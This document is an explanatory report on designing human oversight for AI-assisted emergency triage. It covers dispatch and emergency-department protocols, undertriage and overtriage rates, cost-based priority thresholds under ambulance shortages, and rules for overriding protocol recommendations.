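# Designing human oversight for AI triage decisions made under time pressure

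## What does triage decide, how fast, and where does AI come in?

Triage means sorting patients by how urgently they need help when a service cannot help all of them at once. Emergency medicine often triages the same person twice. First, a dispatcher who cannot see the patient decides over the telephone what to send and how soon. Then a nurse at the hospital decides who sees a doctor first. "Dispatcher" here means anyone who assesses an emergency call or assigns ambulances, and in some services that person is a nurse. Dispatchers and hospital nurses usually work from a protocol, a fixed set of questions and rules that turns answers into a priority level. Structured dispatch protocols date from the 1980s, according to the Emergency Medicine Residents' Association (EMRA) in the United States.

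AI systems now advise on these decisions by processing call audio, proposing priority levels and reordering queues. Services expect a person to oversee the result. How much that person can do depends on which decision the system affects and how long that decision can wait.

### One call, from pick-up to hospital

Mrs Hall, an invented patient, is 78 and lives in an English town. She wakes at two in the morning unable to get her breath, and her daughter dials 999. Breathlessness is hard to triage by telephone because many illnesses cause it. In *Symptom, diagnosis and mortality among respiratory emergency medical service patients*, 47% of the 3,803 people who called 112 with breathing difficulty turned out to have a respiratory disease and 13% a disease of the heart or circulation, while some were simply hyperventilating.

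Ambulance call-takers answered in an average of seven seconds in June 2026, a month with a heatwave and some of the highest call volumes so far, according to *National Ambulance Data* (2026), the monthly figures from the Association of Ambulance Chief Executives (AACE).

The opening questions aim to identify patients who are dying now. Under one of the two triage systems in use in England, the call-taker asks what happened, then whether the patient is conscious and breathing. If the patient is neither, the call receives a cardiac arrest code and the highest level of response, as *Predictors of recognition of out of hospital cardiac arrest* explains. The American Heart Association's *Telecommunicator CPR Recommendations and Performance Measures* set benchmarks of 90 seconds from call to recognition and 150 seconds from call to the caller's first chest compression. In England, the response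 clock for category 1, the most urgent, starts no later than 30 seconds after the call connects, under NHS England's *Ambulance Quality Indicators* (2026).

Mrs Hall is awake and breathing, so the call-taker continues with the questions. Is she alert? Does she have difficulty speaking between breaths? Is she changing colour, or clammy? The daughter relays each question across the bedroom. The call-taker has only the daughter's answers and what can be heard over the phone, and the two can conflict. Patterson (2019), in *Breathing Normally*, discussed a query about a caller who reported difficulty speaking between breaths while the patient could be heard answering at length in full sentences.

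The daughter says yes to the question about speaking, and the software returns a code. Priority Dispatch, which sells the software, says most calls reach this point in under a minute. Independent figures in NFPA Journal (2023) are higher, with an average of 1 minute 18 seconds per call in US centres that followed a national standard and nearly seven minutes in centres that followed none. English services have a reason to finish within four minutes, because the response clock for the lower categories starts 240 seconds after the call connects, even if the call-taker has no code yet.

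Suppose the code puts Mrs Hall in category 2. The standard is an average response time of 18 minutes, with nine in ten patients reached within 40. NHS England has temporarily relaxed the 18-minute target to 30 minutes, and the actual average in May 2026 was 29 minutes 13 seconds (NHS Alliance, 2026).

A second dispatcher assigns the ambulance, often while the call-taker is still on the line giving advice. This takes moments if a vehicle is free. Otherwise, Mrs Hall joins a queue, and a clinician may look at her case again. For category 2 codes on an approved list, services may delay dispatch for up to five minutes while a clinician decides whether the incident suits a fuller telephone assessment, and for up to ten more while the patient waits for that assessment. If the ten minutes run out, the incident automatically returns to its old place in the dispatch queue. Under extreme pressure,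 the two periods can be extended to ten and thirty minutes. Staff can change her category only until a vehicle arrives.

The crew takes the first measurements, which the call-taker did not have. They use these to compute NEWS, the National Early Warning Score, which adds up points for breathing rate, oxygen saturation, any extra oxygen, blood pressure, pulse, alertness and temperature, on a scale from 0 to 20. Mrs Hall breathes 26 times a minute (3 points), has an oxygen saturation of 91% (3 points) and has a pulse of 112 (2 points). Her other readings are normal, so she scores 8. A score of 7 or more warrants an emergency response.

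At the hospital, the crew hands Mrs Hall over. English statistics count handover time beyond 15 minutes as lost, and AACE calculated that in June 2026 the lost time added up to the equivalent of 150 days every day. A triage nurse then has a few minutes to question her, check her vital signs and assign an urgency level. Many European hospitals use the Manchester system, which *The association between urgency level and hospital admission, mortality and resource utilization* describes as 53 flowcharts leading to five colours, from red (immediate) to blue (non-urgent). The nurse has to rule out the most dangerous signs before moving a patient down a colour. Mrs Hall then waits, perhaps for hours, and staff can move her to a more urgent level if she gets worse.

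### The protocols behind the levels

The Medical Priority Dispatch System (MPDS) produced Mrs Hall's code. The ProQA software displays the system's questions, computes the code and, within limits, lets the dispatcher override it. Herr, Bhatia and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing emergency number utilisation is not driven by low-acuity calls*, explain the parts of a code from Berlin's emergency calls: a number for the complaint, a level, a number for the finding that set the level, and sometimes a letter for the circumstances. From lowest to highest, the levels are Omega, Alpha, Bravo, Charlie, Delta and Echo. Mrs Hall's code, 6-D-2, means breathing problems (6), Delta level (D) and difficulty speaking between breaths (2).

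The level names never change, but each service decides what to send for each level. Clawson and Dernocoeur call this principle vital in *The Principles of Emergency Medical Dispatch*. In California's inland counties, ICEMA's *Medical Priority Dispatch Minimum Response Assignments for Emergency Medical Dispatch (EMD) Categories* (2025) assigns a crew trained in advanced life support to all six breathing codes.

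The levels separate patients with the same complaint only coarsely. MPDS has no breathing code below Charlie. *Medical Priority Dispatch System Breathing Problems Protocol Key Question Combinations* (Clawson, Barron and colleagues, 2012) examined 42,000 breathing calls at one centre and found 74% of them at Delta level. Earlier data had shown that patients in this group varied widely in how ill they were. Half of all the calls involved difficulty speaking between breaths. Two patients with Mrs Hall's code may therefore differ greatly, and the person assigning ambulances cannot choose between them from the code alone.

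The Netherlands Triage Standard serves out-of-hours GP centres, ambulance dispatch and emergency departments. A triage nurse checks for immediate danger to life, picks one of 56 complaints and enters the answers to about five questions, and the software returns an urgency level. *Accuracy of telephone triage in patients suspected of transient ischaemic attack* lists six levels: U0 and U1 bring an ambulance, U2 means a doctor within an hour, U3 means a doctor within three hours, and U4 and U5 are for patients who can wait longer or need only advice. The pace is slower at a GP centre than on an ambulance line. In *Accuracy of urgency allocation in patients with shortness of breath* (Spek, Venekamp and colleagues, 2024), calls about breathlessness averaged just under 13 minutes, though some very long calls raised that average.

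American emergency departments usually use the Emergency Severity Index, whose manual is the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023). Teaching material from Texas Tech University's health sciences centre (TTUHSC) reduces the scale to four decisions. A patient who needs life-saving treatment at once is level 1, and one who should not wait is level 2. For everyone else, the nurse predicts how many resources the visit will take, such as blood tests, scans or intravenous drugs. A patient expected to need none is level 5, one resource is level 4, and several is level 3. If a patient who would be level 3 has vital signs in a danger zone, the nurse considers level 2. Levels 3 to 5 therefore measure expected workload as much as danger.

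The Canadian Triage and Acuity Scale also has five levels, each with a target time for seeing a doctor, from immediately to two hours. The nurse selects the patient's complaint from a list, then adjusts the level for vital signs, pain and other modifiers. The Taiwan Triage and Acuity Scale is a computerised adaptation of the Canadian scale.

### Counting the errors

Undertriage means giving a patient a lower priority than their condition needs, and overtriage means giving a higher one. Researchers usually count both by splitting patients into urgent and non-urgent and comparing each patient's priority with what turned out to be wrong with them. The counts below are invented and cover 1,000 calls.

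| | Urgent | Not urgent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as urgent | 80 | 180 | 260 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 720 | 740 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The 20 urgent patients without a flag are undertriaged, and the 180 non-urgent patients with one are overtriaged. Sensitivity is the share of urgent cases flagged, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of non-urgent cases left unflagged, here 720 of 900, also 80%. Positive predictive value is the share of flags that are correct, here 80 of 260, or 31%. It falls as urgent cases get rarer. With 10 urgent patients in the thousand instead of 100, and the same sensitivity and specificity, only 8 of 206 flags would be correct, about 4%.

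Real protocols can do considerably worse. Spek and colleagues traced the final diagnoses of 1,833 adults who had called two Dutch out-of-hours centres with breathlessness, and counted U1 and U2 as high urgency. The Netherlands Triage Standard rated 170 of the 305 callers with a life-threatening illness as high urgency, a sensitivity of 56%. It gave the same rating to 596 of the 1,528 others, a specificity of 61%. The positive predictive value was 22%, barely above the 17% of all callers in the study who had a life-threatening illness. Among callers rated low urgency, 13% had such an illness. The study ran during the COVID-19 pandemic, which raised the share of severe cases, and breathlessness is one of the harder complaints to triage. Even so, AI advice has to beat figures like these, which leave plenty of room for improvement.

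### Where AI comes in

A protocol applies rules that people wrote, while an AI system learns patterns from past cases. *From 911 to Hospital* (Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) uses this difference to distinguish AI from ordinary automation. AI triage systems either recognise a single condition during a call, assign a priority level, or rank patients who are already waiting.

Recognition has to happen while the caller is still talking, and the most common target is cardiac arrest. Software transcribes the audio, a model checks the words for signs of an arrest, and an alert appears on the dispatcher's screen if it finds any. Lee, Kim and Chang (2026) report in *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* that, in a retrospective analysis of Swedish calls, a model recognised arrests at a median of 72 seconds, compared with 94 for the dispatchers.

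When ProQA returned Mrs Hall's code, it was assigning a level. Lee and colleagues describe a model in Singapore that sorted calls into three levels and was right 60.8% of the time, against 47.6% for the call-centre specialists. It overtriaged fewer patients (31.1% against 45.7%) but undertriaged more (8.1% against 6.7%), so we can't tell from its higher accuracy whether patients would be better off.

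Ranking decides who goes first when several patients have similar priority levels and there are too few ambulances. In one American test, GPT-4o mini, a small language model, had to pick the most urgent of four ambulance requests. It agreed with paramedics in 76.5% of cases, and in 93.8% of those where the paramedics were unanimous. The model was therefore most reliable in the cases where paramedics least needed its help. A patient in a queue can usually wait a few minutes, so ranking gives an overseer more time than the other two jobs do.

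The most recent scoping review (a survey of existing research) on dispatch is by Lee and colleagues, who searched six databases for studies published between January 2021 and August 2026 and kept 18 of 692 records. Eleven of the 18 studies built a model from past records and tested it on data from the same source. None of the eleven tested its model on independent data, such as another institution's or population's (external validation), and none checked calibration, which is whether about 20% of patients with a predicted risk of 20% fall ill. Lee and colleagues rated all eleven at high risk of bias. Only two of the 18 were randomised trials, one Danish and one Swedish, and they showed no consistent improvement across dispatch outcomes.

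The review left out conference papers and preprints, where much of computer science appears, and it could not have found commercial systems whose owners never published a study. Its two studies of large language models used versions of GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, so they are a poor guide to what the models of late 2026 could do. Evidence from daily use also seems scarce. *Use of artificial intelligence in the out-of-hospital care settings* (Miles, Brady and colleagues, 2026), a wider survey, covered 236 publications from 2013 to 2024, on topics ranging from ambulance routing to heart-rhythm analysis. Fewer than 15% reported a working clinical deployment, and fewer than 5% reported sustained use with an evaluation.

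### When a person can step in

A protocol or an AI system gives staff a recommendation, which can be a priority, a ranking or an alert. An override is a staff decision that differs from the recommendation, upward if it raises the priority and downward if it lowers it. Services differ in when they let staff override a recommendation.

Some systems require human approval before anything happens. In Dutch triage, the software proposes an urgency level, such as U3, and the nurse accepts or overrules it, with or without asking the supervising GP. The patient has to wait for the nurse's decision, which hardly matters in a 13-minute call. But during a cardiac arrest, every second a dispatcher spends weighing an alert delays the first chest compression.

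Other arrangements let the action go ahead unless somebody stops or changes it. ICEMA's policy requires ambulance crews already on their way to comply when the dispatch centre upgrades, reduces or cancels their response. The English hold on category 2 calls also works partly like this. A clinician has a fixed time to redirect the patient, and if the time runs out, the incident goes back for dispatch. The default action is what happens to a patient if nobody responds in time, and on a busy night it applies to every case the clinicians do not reach.

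Reviewing a call afterwards is too late to help that patient, but it can lead to changes in the protocol, the model or the training. The American Heart Association wants centres to audit every call in which crews attempted resuscitation, recording the delays and the reasons for any arrest the dispatcher did not recognise. It accepts that centres short of money may have to audit only a sample. An audit that starts from confirmed arrests will find those that dispatchers missed, but not the false alarms.

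## Which triage errors cost more, and how should that set the threshold?

For any one patient, undertriage is usually a worse error than overtriage, because an urgent patient who waits too long can die, while sending an ambulance sooner than necessary uses up a journey and adds some risk on the road. How much worse it is determines how likely an urgent need should be before a dispatcher or an AI system gives a caller high priority.

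### A rule for one patient

Let p be the chance that a caller is urgent, Co the cost of one overtriage and Cu the cost of one undertriage. High priority is a mistake only if the caller is not urgent, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × Co. Low priority is a mistake only if the caller is urgent, so its expected cost is p × Cu. High priority is the better choice when

p × Cu > (1 − p) × Co, or, rearranged, p > Co / (Co + Cu).

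If missing an urgent patient (Cu) is 30 times as bad as a false alarm (Co), the threshold for sending an urgent response is a 1/31, or about 3%, chance that the patient is urgent. A dispatcher following this rule would send an urgent response to a caller who was 95% likely not to need one, and would accept up to 30 false alarms to reach one urgent patient.

Pauker and Kassirer worked out the medical version in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), for doctors who must decide on treatment before they are sure of the diagnosis. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives Pauker and Kassirer's formula as 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. Replacing B with Cu and H with Co gives the triage rule. Pauker and Kassirer also covered doctors who can order a test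 first. These doctors withhold treatment when p is low, treat when it is high and test in between. A call-taker's closest equivalent to a test is another question or a call back.

The ratio of 30 is only an illustration, but we can infer ratios from thresholds that people have chosen. *Dispatch Categories as Indicators of Out-of-Hospital Time Critical Interventions* (Levy, Crowe and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1.7 million responses by eight American ambulance systems that use MPDS. The systems' medical directors agreed that when ambulances were short, a dispatcher could safely hold a group of calls if fewer than 1% of patients needed time-critical treatment from the crew and fewer than 5% had a time-critical diagnosis or outcome in the emergency department. They considered holding the calls unsafe if either figure exceeded 10%. Under the formula, a threshold of 1% implies that undertriage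 is 99 times as bad as overtriage, 5% implies 19 times, and 10% implies 9 times. The directors chose round numbers by consensus, so these ratios are at best a rough guide to their values.

The ratio also depends on what counts as urgent. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn that the classic formula fails when the disease is defined partly by the outcome that treatment should prevent, because the outcome then counts twice. Triage services can make a similar mistake. If "urgent" means having a heart attack, Cu must be averaged over all heart attacks, including those in which a delay would have made no difference. If it means that delay would harm the patient, p is much smaller and Cu much larger. A service that takes p from one definition and Cu from the other will set the wrong threshold.

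### When ambulances run short

A threshold of 3% would give almost everyone an urgent ambulance. *Performance measures of the medical priority dispatch system* (Nicoletta, Robitaille-Fortin and colleagues, 2025) covers 96,099 dispatches in the region around Quebec City. Even at the lowest of five priority levels, crews judged 4.7% of patients unstable or potentially unstable. The study left out people who did not go to hospital, so the share among all callers was probably lower. But among Dutch callers with breathlessness, Spek and colleagues found a life-threatening illness in 13% of those rated low urgency.

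The rule gives this answer because it treats Co as fixed. That is reasonable while ambulances are idle, when an unnecessary response means a wasted journey, perhaps a missed meal break for the crew, and the extra crash risk of driving with lights and sirens. Once every ambulance is busy, Co also includes the harm to whoever has to wait.

Suppose 100 people call, 10 of them urgent, and 20 ambulances are free. Rule A flags 15 callers and catches 8 of the urgent ones. Rule B flags the same 15 plus 30 more and catches all 10.

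| | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Callers flagged | 15 | 45 |
| Urgent callers among them | 8 | 10 |
| Urgent callers reached at once if every flagged caller gets an ambulance | 8 | 10 |
| Urgent callers reached at once with 20 ambulances | about 8 | about 4.4 |

With plenty of ambulances, B is better. At a cost ratio of 30, A's 7 overtriages and 2 undertriages total 67 units, while B's 35 overtriages total 35. B is also better by the threshold rule, since 2 of its 30 extra callers are urgent, and that 6.7% is well above the 3% threshold. But if dispatchers spread 20 ambulances at random over B's 45 flagged callers, they immediately reach only about 4.4 of the 10 urgent patients on average. Under A, every flagged caller gets an ambulance, which covers 8 urgent patients, and the five ambulances left over reach about 0.1 more on average. B would need 36 free ambulances to reach 8. B's sensitivity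 is still 100% and A's 80%, because sensitivity doesn't depend on how many ambulances are free.

*Adaptive Learning for the Resource-Constrained Classification Problem* (Shifman Abukasis, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) shows the same reversal with an invented example about COVID-19 tests. A hospital has 1,000 people waiting, 100 of them infected, and a missed infection costs 19 times as much as a false alarm. A model that selects everyone with a fever picks 200 people, 80 of them infected, and its errors cost $500 if there are enough test kits for all 200. If there are only 100 kits, handed out at random among the 200, the cost rises to $1,200. A stricter model that picks 80 people, 60 of them infected, costs $780 either way, so it is the better choice only when kits are short.

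When ambulances are short, each should go to the caller most likely to be urgent, provided that delay would harm all urgent patients equally. If sending an ambulance to a caller with chance p of being urgent takes it away from a caller with chance q, the expected gain is p × Cu and the expected loss is q × Cu. Cu cancels, so the ratio of 30 no longer matters. The order of the queue now matters a great deal, because B's flags in the example do harm only when dispatchers treat all 45 callers alike. If dispatchers first served the 15 callers whom A also flags and sent the last five ambulances to callers among the other 30, they would reach about 8.3 urgent patients.

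A triage error may harm someone who hasn't called yet. Nicoletta and colleagues describe "level 0" coverage, when a service has no ambulance left for the next call. McLay and Mayorga's *A model for optimally dispatching ambulances to emergency calls with classification errors* (2013) accounts for later callers with a mathematical model in which calls arrive one at a time and dispatchers sometimes misjudge their priority. The model selects which ambulance to send to maximize the number of truly high-risk patients reached over the long run, rather than to do the best for the current caller.

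Priority levels used in practice only roughly order calls by urgency. Levy and colleagues examined 162 combinations of complaint and level. The 72 that met the directors' definition of unsafe to hold accounted for 52% of all responses, and the 30 that were safe to hold accounted for only 8%, so dispatchers have few calls they can comfortably delay. Some combinations were also ranked too high or too low. Among patients with allergic reactions at Alpha, the second-lowest level, 37% of those with hospital data had a time-critical outcome, compared with 1.2% for abdominal pain at Charlie, two levels higher. Dispatchers who strictly followed the levels would still respond to the abdominal pain first.

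### How accurate human triage is

These rules assume that somebody can estimate p. *A comparison of two emergency medical dispatch protocols with respect to accuracy* (Torlén, Kurland and colleagues, 2017) tested how well Swedish call-takers sort patients. Trained actors telephoned 53 call-takers with 26 scripts based on real calls, and eight experts agreed in advance on the right priority for each script. Every call-taker handled half the scripts with Medical Index, the three-level protocol then used across most of Sweden, and half with RETTS-A, a four-level prototype. The analysis covered 1,293 calls.

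| | Medical Index | RETTS-A |
|---|---|---|
| Correct priority | 54% | 48% |
| Sensitivity for the top priority | 82.6% | 54.0% |
| Overtriage | 37.9% | 28.6% |
| Undertriage | 6.3% | 23.4% |

The six-point gap in correct priorities greatly understates how much worse RETTS-A's errors were. Per 100 calls, Medical Index produced about 9 more overtriages than RETTS-A and 17 fewer undertriages. RETTS-A would therefore be the better protocol only if an undertriage were at most about half as bad as an overtriage, which hardly anyone believes.

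The comparison was not quite fair to RETTS-A, because the call-takers used Medical Index at work and had only some reading material and a 30-minute lesson on the new protocol. RETTS-A also has four levels, which leaves more ways to be wrong. When Torlén and colleagues merged the top two levels, RETTS-A was correct in 66% of calls, ahead of Medical Index, though merging also means that confusing those two levels no longer counts as an error. The study excluded the most obvious emergencies, which probably lowered both protocols' scores.

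*A registry-based observational study comparing emergency calls assessed by emergency medical dispatchers*, also from Sweden, found similar results in real calls. Dispatchers assigned the same priority as the ambulance crew in 50.7% of 22,345 calls, overtriaged 26.4%, and undertriaged 22.9%.

Hoikka, Länkimäki and colleagues (2016), in *Medical priority dispatch codes*, used NEWS to assess triage in 12,729 ambulance missions in northern Finland and found 23.4% overtriage and 9.2% undertriage. Of the patients whose score put them at high risk, 32% had received one of the two low priorities. The true undertriage rate may be higher, because the researchers treated missing measurements as normal, and crews had not recorded an exact breathing rate for more than half the patients. Among the 4,122 patients with complete measurements, undertriage was 18.5%. Crews probably measured sicker patients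 more thoroughly, so the rate for all patients may lie between 9.2% and 18.5%.

A faster ambulance would not necessarily have changed the outcome for a patient with a high NEWS. In *Preventable deaths following emergency medical dispatch*, Andersen, Johnsen and colleagues (2014) looked for deaths that a faster ambulance might have prevented. Over 18 months, dispatch centres serving three-quarters of Denmark's population gave 94,488 callers a priority below the highest, and 192 of them died on the day they called. Forty cases had too little information to judge. Three outside consultants reviewed the other 152, using patient records and recordings of the calls. They judged that a higher priority might have prevented 18 deaths, or one for every 5,249 lower-priority callers, but would definitely have prevented none.

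In 13 of the 18 cases, the call-taker had not used the protocol or had used it incorrectly. One man who found his 77-year-old mother on the floor said she might have a broken arm and mentioned twice that she was having severe trouble breathing. The call-taker coded a possible fracture, and the mother was in cardiac arrest when the ambulance arrived. In the other five cases, the call-taker had responded reasonably to what the caller said. A nurse who could hear a 62-year-old woman talking and yelling in the background gave her breathing difficulty the second-highest priority. The crew found her blue and in severe distress, and she died.

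The audit counted only deaths before midnight on the day of the call, so it missed later deaths and all lasting injuries. It used Denmark's personal identification numbers to link calls to the population register, and it excluded more than a third of calls because they had no valid number or no dispatch code. Still, preventable deaths after a call is given low priority appear to be far rarer than undertriage as Hoikka and colleagues measured it. Most undertriaged patients survive the delay, so an estimate of Cu has to include them in the average.

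### Tolerances in trauma care

Dispatch has no agreed limits for either error, as Torlén and colleagues note, but trauma care has them for an ambulance crew's decision to take an injured person to a specialist trauma centre or an ordinary hospital. *Accuracy of pre-hospital triage tools for major trauma* (Gianola, Castellini and colleagues, 2021) reports that the American College of Surgeons accepted overtriage of 25% to 50% in 2006 to keep undertriage below 5%, then narrowed the overtriage range to 25% to 35% in 2014 without changing the undertriage limit. *Efficacy of the Protocol for Trauma Team Activation in Taipei* gives the Dutch limit for undertriage as 10% and adds that no inclusive trauma system in the world currently meets either undertriage limit with acceptable overtriage.

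Moving a scoring tool's cut-off to reduce undertriage increases overtriage, and vice versa. Gianola and colleagues list six tools that other researchers had tested on the same 154,476 patients. The Kampala Trauma Score missed only 3.6% of the severely injured but overtriaged 82.8% of the rest, while a version of the Revised Trauma Score missed 66.8% and overtriaged 8.1%. Newer tools tend to allow more undertriage. *'Endless variation on a theme'*, a review of the tools in use, suggests this may be partly because economic evaluations found that very sensitive triage sends too many people to trauma centres to be worth the cost.

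Undertriage in Ontario is far above the college's limit. Tillmann, Nathens and colleagues found in *Triage Accuracy and the 2015 Field Trauma Triage Criteria Update* (2026) that 63.5% of severely injured patients there went first to a hospital that was not a trauma centre. Some lived far from one, and some may have made their own way to hospital. Whether Ontario also had too much overtriage depends on the denominator. Only 12.3% of patients with minor injuries went to a trauma centre, which is well below the college's range, but 52.9% of patients who went to a trauma centre had minor injuries, which is well above it. Both figures come from the same 28,494 people.

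A service with too much undertriage can lower its threshold or try to assess patients more accurately. Quebec's health authorities in effect lowered their threshold in 2023, when they raised the priority of 102 dispatch codes and reduced it for 24. Nicoletta and colleagues report that undertriage fell from 5.9% in 2021 to 4.7% in 2023, while overtriage rose from 75.5% to 77.7%. *Accuracy of Prehospital Triage of Adult Patients With Traumatic Injuries* reports that undertriage at two Dutch ambulance services fell from 31.8% to 26.8% after they adopted a new triage intervention, with no rise in overtriage. Such gains can fade. In Ontario, new guidelines cut undertriage by 15% when they took full effect, but undertriage then grew by 2.4% a year.

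### Was the ambulance wasted if the patient is stable?

Quebec's overtriage figure of 76% started a debate in 2025. The province uses MPDS to code each call but assigns its own priorities to the codes. Nicoletta and colleagues counted the top three of its five levels as urgent dispatches. They counted a patient as urgent if the crew, after assessing and treating the patient at the scene, judged the journey to hospital time-sensitive. Of 75,889 urgent dispatches, 57,484 ended with a stable patient.

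The study defines overtriage as a share of all stable patients, but its published rates are shares of all urgent dispatches. The two rates are almost equal in Quebec's own system. For the standard MPDS levels, which the researchers also tested, the published rate is 74.7%, while the rate under the stated definition would be 67.4%.

In *Lumping disparate emergency dispatch priority levels together creates an assumption error*, a reply on behalf of the International Academies of Emergency Dispatch, Scott, Clawson and colleagues (2025) objected to pooling Charlie, Delta and Echo codes as "urgent". The Academies maintain MPDS and have an obvious interest in its reputation. A patient of 35 or over with chest pain and no other symptoms gets a Charlie code, and the standard response is one advanced ambulance without lights or sirens. If the patient is also clammy or struggling to speak, the code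 is Delta and the ambulance uses lights and sirens.

Levy and colleagues' data partly support this objection. Crews gave time-critical treatment to 6.7% of Charlie patients, 10.2% of Delta patients and 37.7% of Echo patients, so pooling hides how different Echo is. But Charlie and Delta patients had almost identical rates of time-critical outcomes in the emergency department (13.7% and 14.0%). Pooling also explains only a modest part of the Quebec result. Overtriage was still 66% when Nicoletta and colleagues left out the third level, which they too considered hard to classify.

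Scott and colleagues' other, more fundamental objection is that a dispatcher has to act on the risk apparent during the call, and a crew's later finding that the patient is stable does not make the dispatch wrong. The threshold rule supports this. At a threshold of 3%, about 97 of every 100 borderline patients will turn out not to be urgent even if every decision was correct, so finding one patient stable is almost no evidence about whether sending the ambulance was right.

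The share across many patients is more informative, but only alongside a cost ratio and the number of free ambulances. Back pain had the highest overtriage rate in Quebec, at 95%. The other 5% of those callers did need an urgent response, which is still above a threshold of 3%, so sending an urgent response to all of them would be defensible when ambulances are idle but a poor use of the last free one. The 76% is best read as a measure of how much of the fleet goes to patients who could have waited, and much of it may not be error.

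Nicoletta and colleagues defend the crew's judgement as the first reliable record after dispatch, but concede that they had no hospital diagnoses to check it against. They think they probably underestimated overtriage, because some patients get worse while waiting and look more urgent when the crew arrives. A crew can also stabilise a patient who really was in danger, which would lead to an overestimate. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

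Torlén and colleagues avoided the problem by having experts judge only what a call-taker could have learned from the caller. That is the fairer test of a call-taker or an AI system, but it would miss patients like the Danish woman who could be heard yelling, who was given too low a priority even though her call-taker did nothing wrong. Reviewers also need to know the outcome to find those patients and work out what else a call-taker might have asked.

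### Checking downgrades and upgrades

A wrong downgrade harms the patient whose call is under review, so evidence of the error is often in the call itself. Someone comparing the Danish son's words with the fracture code could have seen that the code left out the breathing trouble. This check is most useful before the lower priority takes effect, and the patient can keep the higher priority until someone has made it. A service may also restrict who can downgrade calls.

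Random audits are a poor way to find the worst downgrades. At the Danish rate, a reviewer who listened to 500 lower-priority calls would have less than a one in ten chance of hearing one that preceded a potentially preventable death. The service has to start from deaths and emergency admissions and work back to the calls, which requires linked records. It should also compare how often different groups of patients are wrongly given a low priority. *EMCC dispatch priority for trauma patients in Norway* found that 85% of severely injured patients received a high priority, but older patients and women were more likely than others to be wrongly given a low one.

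A wrong upgrade mostly harms someone else, who may be waiting on another line, so a reviewer can't judge the harm from the call alone. Holding each upgrade for a second opinion would also delay the patients who need it. It is usually better to let the upgrade go ahead and monitor the totals: how many callers have high priority, how many ambulances are free and who is still waiting. Reviewing random samples works well here because overtriage is so common. A sample of 100 urgent dispatches in Quebec would have included about 76 stable patients.

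The total number of upgrades matters even more with AI, because a system that upgrades a few extra callers an hour can leave no ambulances free even if each upgrade looks harmless. Acting on every AI alert for cardiac arrest also means sending extra ambulances. Once no ambulance is free, moving one caller up the queue moves another down, so whoever checks the change needs to look at both calls.

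## What do fixed protocols gain by limiting judgement, and what do they miss?

ProQA, the software that produced Mrs Hall's code, never offers the call-taker a downward override, which prevents one kind of wrong downgrade. It limits upward overrides too, and many services switch those off. The people who built and bought it chose these limits so that staff would ask the same questions and act on the answers in the same way.

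### From answers to a code

The call-taker first picks a complaint from a list of more than thirty, which brings up questions specific to that complaint. Once the call-taker has entered enough answers to determine a code, a "Send" screen opens with that code in green. *Green vs. Yellow*, a column by ProQA trainer Braunschweiger, explains the options from there. Selecting the green code accepts it. If higher-level codes appear in yellow, the call-taker can override the green code by selecting one of them. After leaving the screen, the call-taker can still override whenever the arrows on a "Reconfigure Response" button turn yellow.

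Every override code ends in zero so that auditors can find it. Suppose Mrs Hall's daughter had answered no to the question about speaking between breaths, and ProQA had returned a Charlie code. A call-taker who could hear Mrs Hall gasping might have raised it to Delta, and the record would show 6-D-0 instead of 6-D-2.

Few call-takers seem to be allowed to override ProQA. When Braunschweiger asks his classes whether their agency permits it, the answer is "invariably" no. This is one trainer's experience, not a survey, but the reason he hears, that agencies adopted ProQA partly to take subjectivity out of the decision, is plausible. He would allow overrides within narrow limits, with a written reason for each and a review afterwards. He thinks call-takers should override only when the response attached to the code looks inadequate for the patient, because the software has no information about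 local ambulances and crews.

Call-takers sometimes select an override, recorded as a code ending in zero, because the rules require it, not as a judgement of their own. London Ambulance Service's *Control Services* (2017), a set of call-taking rules, ordered some overrides. For certain injuries, call-takers had to ask whether the limb was grossly deformed or the bone visible, and if so select the Bravo override. For emergency text messages, they first entered "unknown" for every question and then selected the Delta override. Counting every code that ended in zero as a disagreement with the protocol would have wrongly included these calls.

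### The case for the script

Advocates of strict protocols argue first for consistency. Salvucci, a Californian medical director commenting on research from London in *Dispatchers vs. MPDS* (2007), reasoned that a protocol refined over many years reflects the experience of thousands of similar calls. For *Nurses' views of using computerized decision support software in NHS Direct* (2004), O'Cathain, Sampson and colleagues interviewed 24 nurses from different clinical backgrounds who worked on England's telephone advice line in 2000. The nurses also valued the software for keeping their advice consistent, and for covering illnesses they knew little about. Only one felt quite confident assessing callers without it.

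A script also gives supervisors something to check, which they need because people overestimate how closely they follow one. In *Doing It Right*, Clawson (2026) recalls asking the head of an American dispatch centre how well her staff complied with MPDS, which he invented. She guessed a B+ or an A−, but a review of 20 calls put compliance below 50%. Feedback can raise compliance. In *Effect of a comprehensive quality management process on compliance with protocol*, Clawson, Cady and colleagues report that dispatchers' average compliance rose from 76.4% over two months without feedback to 96.2% over two months with it.

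Staff seem to skip more of the required questions when guidance is looser. Miko (2021), in *The Use of Guidelines Is A Dispatch Placebo*, cites a University of Sheffield comparison of two British centres. Compliance with the vital and mandatory questions was 95.2% at the centre with a protocol and 40.3% at the one with guidelines. *Quality of clinical aspects of call handling* found that staff at Dutch out-of-hours centres asked so few of the obligatory questions that even a correct decision could only be an educated guess.

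New staff probably gain the most from a script. In *Implementing telephone triage in general practice*, some nurses with no triage experience found the software a useful training tool, while more experienced colleagues chose not to use it or ignored its suggestions.

Fixed protocols can also protect services and staff from blame. Clawson (2016), in *The Best Protection*, promised services that follow the current script "the best protection against liability", and one of the NHS Direct nurses called the software "a safety net for the patient and a safety net for me". But a protocol can protect the call-taker without protecting the patient. A call-taker who reads out every question and sends the green code is easy to defend, even if the patient was an exception that the rules did not foresee.

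Much of this evidence comes from people who develop or promote protocols, and most of it measures whether staff asked the questions, not whether patients got the right priority. *The accuracy of medical dispatch*, a systematic review of 18 articles, rated the evidence on correct prioritisation as low to very low. The Danish audit of deaths supports protocols better, because call-takers had skipped or misused the protocol in most of the potentially preventable cases. In another Danish study, *Safety, efficiency and health-related quality of telephone triage*, physicians assessed 1,294 recorded out-of-hours calls and found clinically relevant undertriage in 3.7% of those handled by nurses using decision software and 7.3% of those handled by GPs. However, the nurses overtriaged more, and they differed from the GPs in training as well as in software.

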